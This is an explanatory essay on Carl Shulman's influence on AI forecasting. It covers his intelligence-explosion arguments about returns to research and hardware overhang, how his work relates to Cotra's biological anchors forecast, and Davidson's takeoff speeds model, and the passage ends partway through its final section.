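# Carl Shulman's influence on research into AI timelines and takeoff

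## What did Carl Shulman argue about how AI could speed up its own progress?

In an intelligence explosion, progress in artificial intelligence (AI) accelerates because AI does the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) credit the hypothesis to Good and to later writers such as Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. Carl Shulman's contribution was mostly to ask how strong the feedback would be and to look for data that might answer the question.

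Shulman's argument bears on forecasts of both AI timelines and AI takeoff. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. That level is often transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having significant abilities to far surpassing humans, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens.

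Shulman studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard, then law at New York University. Around 2010 he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2023 he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He has published fairly little on AI. Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists some short conference papers and a 2012 paper with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on evolution and the difficulty of AI, alongside many blog posts on charity, migration and farmed animals. The timeline does not cover "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts" that it mentions.

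His reputation therefore rests heavily on what other people report. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview of June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that many former guests had told him "a lot of their biggest ideas have come directly from Carl", especially ideas about the intelligence explosion. Patel named neither the guests nor the ideas, so his remark doesn't show where any particular argument came from, but it is good evidence that people in the field regard Shulman as a source. Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), said that nobody else had done more to shape his own picture of the future.

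### The input-output argument

The method Shulman most wanted to explain to Patel compares what goes into research with what comes out. His main example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covered a period in which the computing operations a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. Shulman said he had done an early version of this analysis about ten years before the interview, while at MIRI, with data mainly from Intel and the large chip manufacturers.

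A millionfold increase in performance is about 19.9 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in research labour is about 4.2. Performance therefore doubled about 4.8 times for each doubling of research labour. This ratio is called the returns to research, and Shulman puts it at "four to five".

When people do the research, returns of 4.8 produce steady progress as long as somebody keeps hiring, because better chips do not create more engineers. If AI does the research, twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of it, so each doubling of performance also doubles the workforce.

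If the first doubling takes 12 months and returns to research are 4.8, the second needs 2^(1/4.8), or about 1.16, times as much work. But the workforce has also doubled, so the second takes 1.16 ÷ 2 = 0.58 times as long, or 6.9 months. The third takes 4.0 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the returns to research, so doublings get shorter only if r is above one.

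| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 12 months | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

In the top row, the infinite series of doublings would take only about 28 months in total. Nothing real can double infinitely many times in 28 months, so some assumption must fail before then. In the bottom row, AI still does all the research and doubles its workforce each time, but progress slows because each doubling needs about 2.4 times as much work as the last.

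The example makes four assumptions. The first is that AI does all of the research, so no step waits for a person. The second is that no other input is scarce. Shulman added this condition himself, saying that any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however abundant the rest are. For research on AI software, the most likely bottleneck is computing power, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the best objection to such an explosion. The third assumption is that improvements go into use without delay, which is false for chips because a new design takes months to manufacture. The fourth is that no physical limit is near.

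### Ideas that get harder to find

Many readers of the same chip data have drawn the opposite conclusion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. For chips, Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues, whose data run from 1971 to 2014, and describes an 18-fold drop in research productivity, the inverse of Shulman's 18-fold rise in labour. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with AI would not help, because the problem gets harder no matter who works on it. Even a mild decline in productivity would become severe when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

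Shulman grants that ideas get harder to find, but argues that an AI workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty. If AI had been doing the research while computing improved a millionfold, the workforce would have grown about a millionfold too, and an 18-fold increase in the work would have been, in his word, "trivial". Shulman is right about the arithmetic. Progress can accelerate even as productivity per researcher falls, and the growing difficulty stops the acceleration only if returns drop below one.

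Thorstad's case is stronger here, because returns may well drop below one at some point. The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Shulman told Patel that the returns on chip research were probably somewhat lower by 2023 than they had been historically, and that physical limits would eventually make further gains impossible. An average over 1971–2014 doesn't show how many doublings remain before that happens.

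Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computation have brought roughly linear gains in performance. Shulman's case depends on this less than one might expect because, as he told 80,000 Hours, it mostly needs AI to reach the upper range of human ability and then to exist in very large numbers. A million times the computation can run a million times as many AI workers, even though it won't make weather forecasts a million times better. Thorstad is mainly arguing against the stronger claim that machines will come to exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice.

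### Why software would come first

Shulman expects the early part of an intelligence explosion to happen mostly in software, and uses the chip figures only as an illustration. A better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards, while a better AI program can run immediately on every suitable chip that already exists. Software progress therefore comes close to meeting the worked example's third assumption, that there is no delay.

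Researchers measure progress in software by how much less computation a task needs than it used to. Effective compute is computation adjusted for better algorithms, so halving the computation a task needs counts as doubling effective compute. Shulman told Patel that better algorithms were doubling effective compute in less than a year, a figure he took from the research group Epoch, while the number of people producing the improvements took several years to double. He expects each doubling to need 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the one before. By the formula above, that implies returns of roughly 2.3 to 3.1, which is lower than for chips but still well over one.

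He also suggested that software's doubling time might start at eight months, fall to four, then two, and then approach one. These figures are points along the way, not successive doublings. If AI were doing all the work, and each doubling needed 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the last, the fall from eight months to one would take about five doublings.

The history of chips can't tell us the returns to software research, because the two fields have different problems and may differ in how far they have used up their easier ideas, the kind of depletion Thorstad describes. There is less evidence on software itself, and Shulman pointed out that part of what looks like software progress comes from buying more chips, since researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and some algorithms only pay off in large models. Historically, the number of researchers and the stock of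 chips grew together. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of researchers would soar while the stock of chips hardly changed, and no past period resembles that. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the returns to software research as a separate quantity to estimate.

The chip data also do not show whether returns would hold up if the workforce doubled every few months, because the 18-fold rise took 43 years, or about 7 per cent growth a year.

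Shulman also thinks that AI starts to speed up its own progress well before it matches people at everything. The effect depends on how much AI raises researchers' productivity. An office machine that raises it by 0.1 per cent changes nothing, but AI that raises the productivity of AI researchers by 50 or 100 per cent might cut the doubling time of software from eight months to four, and the next generation of AI would then add more. Such AI could be this useful despite glaring weaknesses because it is cheap. Its users can run it thousands of times where they would employ one person, take a majority vote among its answers, or have it write more practice problems for training its successors than any human staff could.

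Shulman argued that an intelligence explosion would be far advanced by the time AI had no weaknesses left. "Human level AI is deep, deep into an intelligence explosion," he said. He noted that chip factories were already producing tens of millions of advanced processors a year. If each could do the work of 40 or more existing researchers, by working around the clock at the level of the best people, the field would grow from tens of thousands of researchers to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

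Patel objected that a few exceptional scientists may account for most advances, in which case automating everybody else's work would achieve little. Shulman thought there was "a lot of truth" in this. A self-driving car that drives almost as well as a person, for example, is close to worthless if it crashes ten times as often. He said that the stronger such effects are, the more of the gain comes late, when AI can do the whole job.

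### Hardware overhang

Shulman was thinking about the stock of existing computers long before he talked to Patel. According to Rice, his earliest public writing on the subject is a pair of guest posts from 22 and 23 November 2008. The posts were part of a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI could improve itself very fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the debate in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

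The first post concerns brain emulations, computer programs that copy the workings of a scanned human brain, but its small model applies to any AI that can do research. Let *s* be the researcher-years spent so far on improving the software, *h* the hardware available, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* in turn depends on *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, growth proceeds by steady doublings. If *e* rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time. The faster case is already the condition that returns to software research exceed one, although Shulman had no data to put into it in 2008. He concluded instead that the effect of software research depends on *h*, because a given improvement adds few researchers when the hardware base is small and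 many when it is large. The same research can therefore lead to little further progress in one case and take off in the other.

Hanson replied that Shulman had confused having wealth with having an advantage in creating more of it, since anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that the only project that knew how to make cheap emulations could buy research labour far more cheaply than its rivals, and would earn more by keeping the secret for a while than by selling it. Their dispute was mainly about whether one project would pull ahead of all the others, not about the feedback itself.

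Two years later, Shulman and the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote the conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). It starts from an argument then popular among optimists, that computers as powerful as the brain will soon be cheap, that software to match will follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the claim about software, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to write the program. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

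Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarizes the argument. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can barely afford to run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving for years while researchers search for the missing ideas. When they find them, there will be a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power already exists to run many copies of the new AI immediately. For example, if the ideas come ten years after the hardware is good enough, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the money that would once have paid for one copy pays for 32. AI then comes late, but takeoff is sharp. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an AI that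 is both late and gradual, and worried that a sharp takeoff would catch societies unprepared.

Parts of this argument now look dated. One premise is that few spare computers would be available to an early AI. By 2023 Shulman was telling Patel that a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would involve enough computing power to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds, which is a large overhang even if AI comes early. Another premise in 2010 was that software progress is slow because the work has to happen in sequence. In Sandberg's example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. In 2023 Shulman said that the intuition that calendar time matters more than the number of researchers "doesn't bear out super well", and that AI could in any case think 10 or 100 times faster than people. He did not present data for this,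 though his later view depends heavily on it. If the need to work in sequence limits software research, millions of AI copies would achieve much less than the worked example suggests.

### From software to the wider economy

Shulman expects the feedback to have spread to physical production by the time software gains reach their limit. At present, an economy that builds more factories soon lacks people to work in them, so each additional factory is worth less. If AI and robots can do the work, they can build more chips, robots and factories, which then build still more, and the size of the human population no longer limits growth. The speed of growth then depends on how long the whole system takes to produce a copy of itself.

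Shulman told Patel that robots would be scarce at first, so AI would direct human workers through phones and headsets while factories converted to making robots, much as American industry converted to making arms in the Second World War. Car makers produce over 60 million vehicles a year, and by weight that capacity would be enough for about a billion human-sized robots. For the whole system to double in a year, a factory that normally earns back its cost over ten years would have to do so in one, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman thinks that mass production, better technology and the disappearance of wages would offset this. He estimates that the number of robots would double in less than a year at first, and then in months.

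A year later he worked through the parts separately for 80,000 Hours:

- An advanced AI chip cost about $30,000. If it could do the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, it would earn its price in 300 hours, less than two weeks of continuous running.
- An industrial robot cost $50,000 to $100,000 and, with good enough software, could replace several workers. With the improvements he expects from mass production, it would pay for itself in well under a year.
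- The best solar panels already returned the energy spent on making them in under a year. Allowing for another tenfold improvement or so, he thought energy supply could reach a doubling time of one month.

The world economy, by comparison, takes about 15 years to double. However, the chip and robot figures are financial and depend on today's wages and prices, which would change radically in such an economy. Shulman warned Patel that financial and physical returns would diverge. A chip can earn back its price in two weeks even if nobody can build another chip factory that quickly. The solar figure is closer to a true rate of copying, but its one-month version depends on technology that does not exist yet.

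Shulman pointed to biology as proof that fast copying is physically possible. Cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours on sunlight, duckweed can double in a couple of days, and fruit flies, which have small brains, can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an industrial economy is very complicated. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to the effort of finding food, noting that breeders have produced chickens that grow enormous in six weeks when given unlimited food. People also need years of schooling, whereas a fully trained AI can be copied onto a new computer.

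Growth would stop at natural limits such as sunlight, minerals and the planet's ability to shed waste heat. Those limits are far away. Sunlight, for example, delivers thousands of times the energy that humanity uses. In 2024 Shulman thought it more likely than not that a transition broadly like this would begin within 20 years. He was unsure whether software alone could drive the early explosion, but more confident that software and hardware together would bring a period of rapid growth. When Wiblin asked what might slow it down, he singled out processes that take a fixed time however many workers are assigned to them, such as growing a crystal or waiting for an experiment's result. He had not found a good candidate that would hold up the whole system, and he asked for suggestions.

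## How much of Ajeya Cotra's timelines forecast can be traced to Shulman?

Ajeya Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy when she wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), the best-known AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, mention a survey of whose views on AI timelines people adopt, in which Cotra's report ranked second, after people's own judgement. One of Cotra's estimates uses the computation that evolution needed to produce human beings. Shulman and Nick Bostrom had estimated the same quantity eight years earlier, but Cotra credited the report's origins to other people.

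### How the forecast works

In 2021 Cotra told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. If so, the funder could make specific bets on the institutions and methods likely to produce it, whereas slower projects such as working with high-school students would look better if transformative AI was at least 30 years away. Her forecast counted AI as transformative if it made the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

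Cotra started with the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated its computing power at about 10^15 FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Cotra multiplied this estimate by ten because things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

That gives the computation needed to run a suitable model, but training one takes far more. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, learned from text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra therefore estimated the data needed by extrapolating from how existing models need more as they get larger. She was least sure about the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a model must act before feedback shows whether it did well. A longer horizon means that each piece of feedback takes more computation.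 The horizon might be seconds for a model that answers customers' calls, but years for one that learns new skills as efficiently as a person, because natural selection shaped that ability over whole generations.

Cotra combined six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP to train, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
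| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

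The remaining 10 per cent went to the possibility that none of the six would be enough.

Three trends then determine the date. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would double every two years from $1 billion in 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. On her figures, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Together, the three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, which is enough to reach the medium-horizon anchor in the mid-2040s. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecast across all the anchors gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost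 80 per cent by 2100.

### What evolution shows about AI

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence fairly soon, because evolution produced it without foresight and engineers have foresight.

The problem is an observation selection effect, a bias that occurs because only some situations have observers. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one planet in 10^1000. Everyone who wonders how hard it is will still live on a planet where it evolved. So nobody can tell from the mere fact that people evolved on Earth whether intelligence evolves easily or only with extreme luck.

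How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. According to the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. That makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of what biologists find, and Shulman and Bostrom accepted that some readers would think this proves too much. According to the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of their kind. On that view, human evolution alone is weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, and the rest of the fossil record becomes relevant.

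For example, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed memory and tool use, and crows and elephants did too, on other branches. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence arose in the observers' own ancestry, but it doesn't guarantee that these abilities also evolved repeatedly elsewhere. This is good evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals isn't extraordinarily hard. It is weaker evidence about the earlier and later steps, because the worm may already have had some rare and lucky feature, and no other surviving species has reached the human level.

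The timing of evolution on Earth is also evidence about how many very improbable steps led to intelligence. If there were several, then on planets that complete them before becoming uninhabitable, the steps tend to be about equally far apart, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left. With seven such steps, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did, and with more steps the share would be smaller. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one very hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not refute it.

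### Two estimates of evolution's computation

Engineers might also try to repeat evolution inside a computer. To estimate the computing power needed, Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 living insects with 100,000 neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, and added a factor of ten for all other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about 1 to 10^10 FLOP per second, depending on the level of detail. They calculated that a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Their lowest inputs multiply out to about 10^34, so the bottom of the range looks a thousand times too low.

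Cotra used worms instead of insects. She assumed that the average ancestor had a brain like a nematode's, which performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, and that nervous systems have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

To compare the 2012 range with Cotra's total, it has to be converted from FLOP per second. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, it comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is near the bottom of that range, and slightly below it if the range should start at 10^34 FLOP per second. The estimates therefore agree only if the crudest simulation of a neuron is good enough.

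The two calculations are more alike in their reasoning than in their numbers. Both start with the first nervous systems, ignore the earlier evolution of cells, and add up brain activity across the animal kingdom, with the smallest animals accounting for most of the total. But Shulman and Bostrom treated their result as an upper bound, because much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Engineers might save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and they saw no way to tell which. A century of progress at the historical rate would not supply the full amount of computing power, and they doubted that the savings would be large enough to close the gap. Cotra took 10^41 as a possible requirement, gave it a probability, and combined it with forecasts of budgets and algorithms to get a date. The 2012 paper has no forecast of that kind.

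Later critics of Cotra's evolutionary anchor raised some issues that Shulman and Bostrom had already considered. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that rerunning evolution would mean simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. Shulman and Bostrom had thought that a simpler, artificial environment would probably work better than a copy of nature. Ahuja and Schmidt found that the modest environments Sempere had in mind would add a negligible amount to 10^41, whereas a molecular simulation of the whole Earth would take 10^60. Citing Ege Erdil, they also listed the selection effect as an objection and estimated that it could raise the requirement by up to six orders of magnitude. Cotra's three-factor calculation does not account for this effect. Ahuja and Schmidt's own estimate, based on the energy that the Earth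 receives from the Sun, was about 2 × 10^40, close to Cotra's.

### Credit for the report

In a note at the start of the part of her report that sets out the anchors, Cotra writes that the work "emerged from discussions with our technical advisors Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano". Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano is an AI alignment researcher. She adds that the project had broadened considerably since then and that the conclusions were her own. She does not mention Shulman in the note. In the evolution calculation that Sempere quotes, Cotra cites a database of when groups of species diverged and a blog post on animal populations, but not the 2012 paper.

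When Filan asked what the public had known before her report, Cotra described a 1990s tradition she associated with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Writers in that tradition estimated the brain's computing power and expected human-level AI once a computer of that power cost $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra thought their forecasts were too early, because somebody would still have to find the right program, and that search also takes computation. Her report included the computation needed for the search. She thought this "might've been done very briefly in public before", but believed hers was the first thorough public treatment.

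The 2012 paper would fit that description, since it estimates how much computation engineers would need to copy evolution's search. But Cotra did not say which earlier work she meant. She also could have got the idea of using evolution without Shulman, because Moravec had been using it to argue for AI since 1976, and Shulman and Bostrom were replying to him. Shulman's 2010 paper with Anders Sandberg also began from the claim that computers as powerful as the brain would soon be cheap, so he and Cotra were both working on a problem that others had already raised.

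Christiano is the most concrete connection. Shulman and Bostrom thanked him, among others, for comments and discussion, and he was later one of Cotra's two named advisers. He therefore knew the earlier work, but this doesn't show that he passed any of it on to her. Shulman also advised Open Philanthropy, where unrecorded conversations could easily have happened. On this evidence, the case for Shulman's influence rests on the resemblance between the earlier work and Cotra's forecast, and on a shared institution.

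Even if the evolution anchor were shown to derive from Shulman's work, that would account for only a small part of the forecast. Cotra gives that anchor 10 per cent of the weight and the three anchors for brain-sized models 65 per cent in total. Those three depend on Carlsmith's work on the brain and on measurements of how neural networks learn, and the 2012 paper has nothing comparable to either.

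### The missing feedback and the forecast's record

The idea most closely associated with Shulman, that AI would speed up AI research, does not affect the dates in Cotra's forecast. In her model, algorithms improve at a set pace however capable AI becomes. She expected that a transformative model might speed up research more than tenfold, including research on stronger AI, but only after it had been built, so the speedup does not make it arrive sooner. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, later added this feedback from AI to AI research, which moved the median about ten years earlier.

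In February 2026 Alexander reviewed the forecast's record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought Cotra had been right about the things her critics most doubted. AI had improved mainly through more computation, and she had come close on spending and prices. Her large mistake was about algorithms, which she had expected to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The real figure, from Epoch's data, was about 200 per cent.

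The low estimate came mostly from a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimize for a transformative task that no AI can yet do. Later work showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

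According to Epoch's data, effective compute grew almost elevenfold a year. Compounded at that rate, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor seven or eight years after 2025, instead of nearly twenty. When John Crox put the same data into Davidson's version of the model in 2025, he got a date of 2030. Alexander attributed the error to algorithms improving faster than Cotra had assumed. He did not attribute it to the missing feedback, because he thought self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect.

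Astral Codex Ten also revisits two older criticisms. Yudkowsky had argued that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thought this had not happened, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research had complained that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single fixed values for price and efficiency trends. That criticism has held up well, because the report gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters in 2026 considered most likely.

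Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. Alexander guessed that by 2026 she expected transformative AI sooner still.

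## How did Shulman's ideas enter Tom Davidson's model of takeoff?

The clearest written credit to Shulman is in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a long attempt to calculate how fast AI takeoff would be. Tom Davidson, who wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, begins the acknowledgements by thanking Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". He also thanks Epoch for programming his model and thanks 27 other people, including Cotra and Christiano, for feedback, but Shulman is the only person he thanks for introducing ideas.

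Davidson doesn't list the ideas. In the first part of the full report, he mentions Shulman twice more, once about how fast AI might think and once about an experiment with chess programs. Both passages concern details rather than the core of the argument.

The ideas reached Davidson before Shulman explained them at length in public. Someone who did much of the engineering recalls that Davidson had the basic model working in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Open Philanthropy published the report early in 2023, and Shulman's interview with Patel followed that June. Shulman's 2008 posts and his 2010 paper with Sandberg were already public, but they contain only part of the argument, so Davidson most likely learned the rest through private conversation. The acknowledgement establishes that Shulman influenced Davidson. Similarities between the interview and the report would not be enough to show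 this, since Shulman could have read Davidson's report first.

### From training runs to takeoff

Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made this a priority, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. He started at 20 per cent because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might reach 5 per cent, while at 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world.

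Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extends Cotra's forecast. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI, because Davidson considered AGI harder to build. He guessed that AI able to do 20 per cent of the tasks would need 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP.

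The evidence for that ratio in Open Philanthropy's summary of the report is weak and inconsistent. The language model GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might close the gap, which suggests a ratio of about 100,000. Studies of people's brains suggest a much smaller one. A brain 10 per cent larger goes with roughly five more IQ points, and extrapolating far beyond the data suggests that a brain ten times larger would gain about 120, which might take only 100 times as much training. The ratio would also be smaller if companies found partial automation of jobs so awkward that they waited for AI that could do nearly everything. Davidson thought the ratio could plausibly be as low as 10 or as high as 100 million.

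How long takeoff lasts then depends on how fast developers can increase the effective compute in their largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Here "software" is the number of FLOP with 2020 algorithms needed to match one FLOP with current algorithms. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson expected investment to rise quickly once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI could earn. He guessed that human effort would then grow by about 17 per cent a year in hardware research and about 25 per cent in software research. Developers would also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, until they had little room to increase it further. If people did all the research, effective compute would roughly triple each year and grow 10,000-fold in about eight years.

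### When AI does part of the research

To add the feedback from AI to AI research, Davidson assumed that research consists of many tasks and that AI takes them over gradually. In the simplest version of his model, the research input for software in a given year is

I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

where *I* is the research input, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. When *f* is zero, only the number of people matters. When *f* is one, only the amount of AI matters.

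A second equation turns this input into progress:

growth rate of software = r × growth rate of cumulative research input

where *r* is the returns to research and the cumulative input is the sum of *I* over all years so far. As in Shulman's chip example, once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if *r* is above one.

Better software feeds back into research in two ways. Developers can train AI that does more of the tasks, which raises *f*, and they can run more copies of it, which raises *C*. Hardware research works similarly, except that it also needs laboratories and machines:

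I = K^α × (L^(1 − f) × C^f)^(1 − α)

*K* is the amount of physical equipment, and α is the share of tasks that only equipment can do. Davidson set α at 0.3 for hardware research. He used the same equation for the whole economy, with α at 0.5 and output in place of research input. A larger economy can then pay for larger training runs, which completes the third loop.

These equations overstate the effect of partial automation. If AI does half the tasks, a millionfold increase in *C* raises *I* a thousandfold, even though people still do the other half at their old pace. Davidson simulated a version that limits this effect. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, and by at most 1/(1 − x)^3, however many copies of AI are running. Automating half the tasks therefore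 multiplies output by between two and eight. The exponent of three is Davidson's best guess at how strongly the remaining tasks limit output, and he called the evidence for it only weakly relevant. In this version, a fixed share of software research also consists of running experiments, which only physical computing power can do.

### What the simulations showed

Davidson supplied the framework for the Full Takeoff Model and chose the preferred values for its inputs. Epoch's Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and their colleagues wrote the code and ran it. They also wrote a short mathematical description of the model and built a public website where anyone can run it with different inputs.

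With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it does some. He then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The median was 2.9 years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12.5. One reason the median is below five is that Davidson rejected inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy, which ruled out many of the longest takeoffs. Another is that he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

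The acceleration is easiest to see in the median doubling times as full automation approaches:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Software doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The model probably overstates how fast world output would grow, because it assumes that businesses adopt new AI without delay. It also leaves out the supply of training data and any sudden jump in ability. After allowing for such omissions, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened the range, with a 10 per cent chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10 per cent chance of more than 20. He expected AI to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks less than a year after AGI.

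Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. Davidson found that 74 per cent of simulations met this definition when the median training requirement was about 10^36 FLOP, but only 49 per cent when it was about 10^31. He agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but argued that it could still be very fast.

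Davidson's model brings Cotra's median date forward by ten years, to 2043. In his comparison of best guesses, he attributed about six of those years to the feedback from AI and about two to faster growth in spending.

Davidson also adopted Cotra's low estimate of progress in algorithms. Data on image recognition suggested returns to software research of about 2.5, but he halved this to 1.25 to match her assumption that progress towards AGI would be slower. Keeping 2.5 would have brought AGI about three years closer and shortened takeoff. Alexander later found that algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra expected, which suggests that the model's starting rate of software progress was too low. This finding alone doesn't show that returns were higher, because returns also depend on how fast the research effort grew.

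### Shulman's part and Davidson's

Several parts of the report closely resemble what Shulman later told Patel. Both men used data from Bloom and colleagues to estimate the returns to chip research, and Davidson's figure of 5.2 for recent graphics chips is close to Shulman's "four to five". Both expected the explosion to be faster in software than in hardware.

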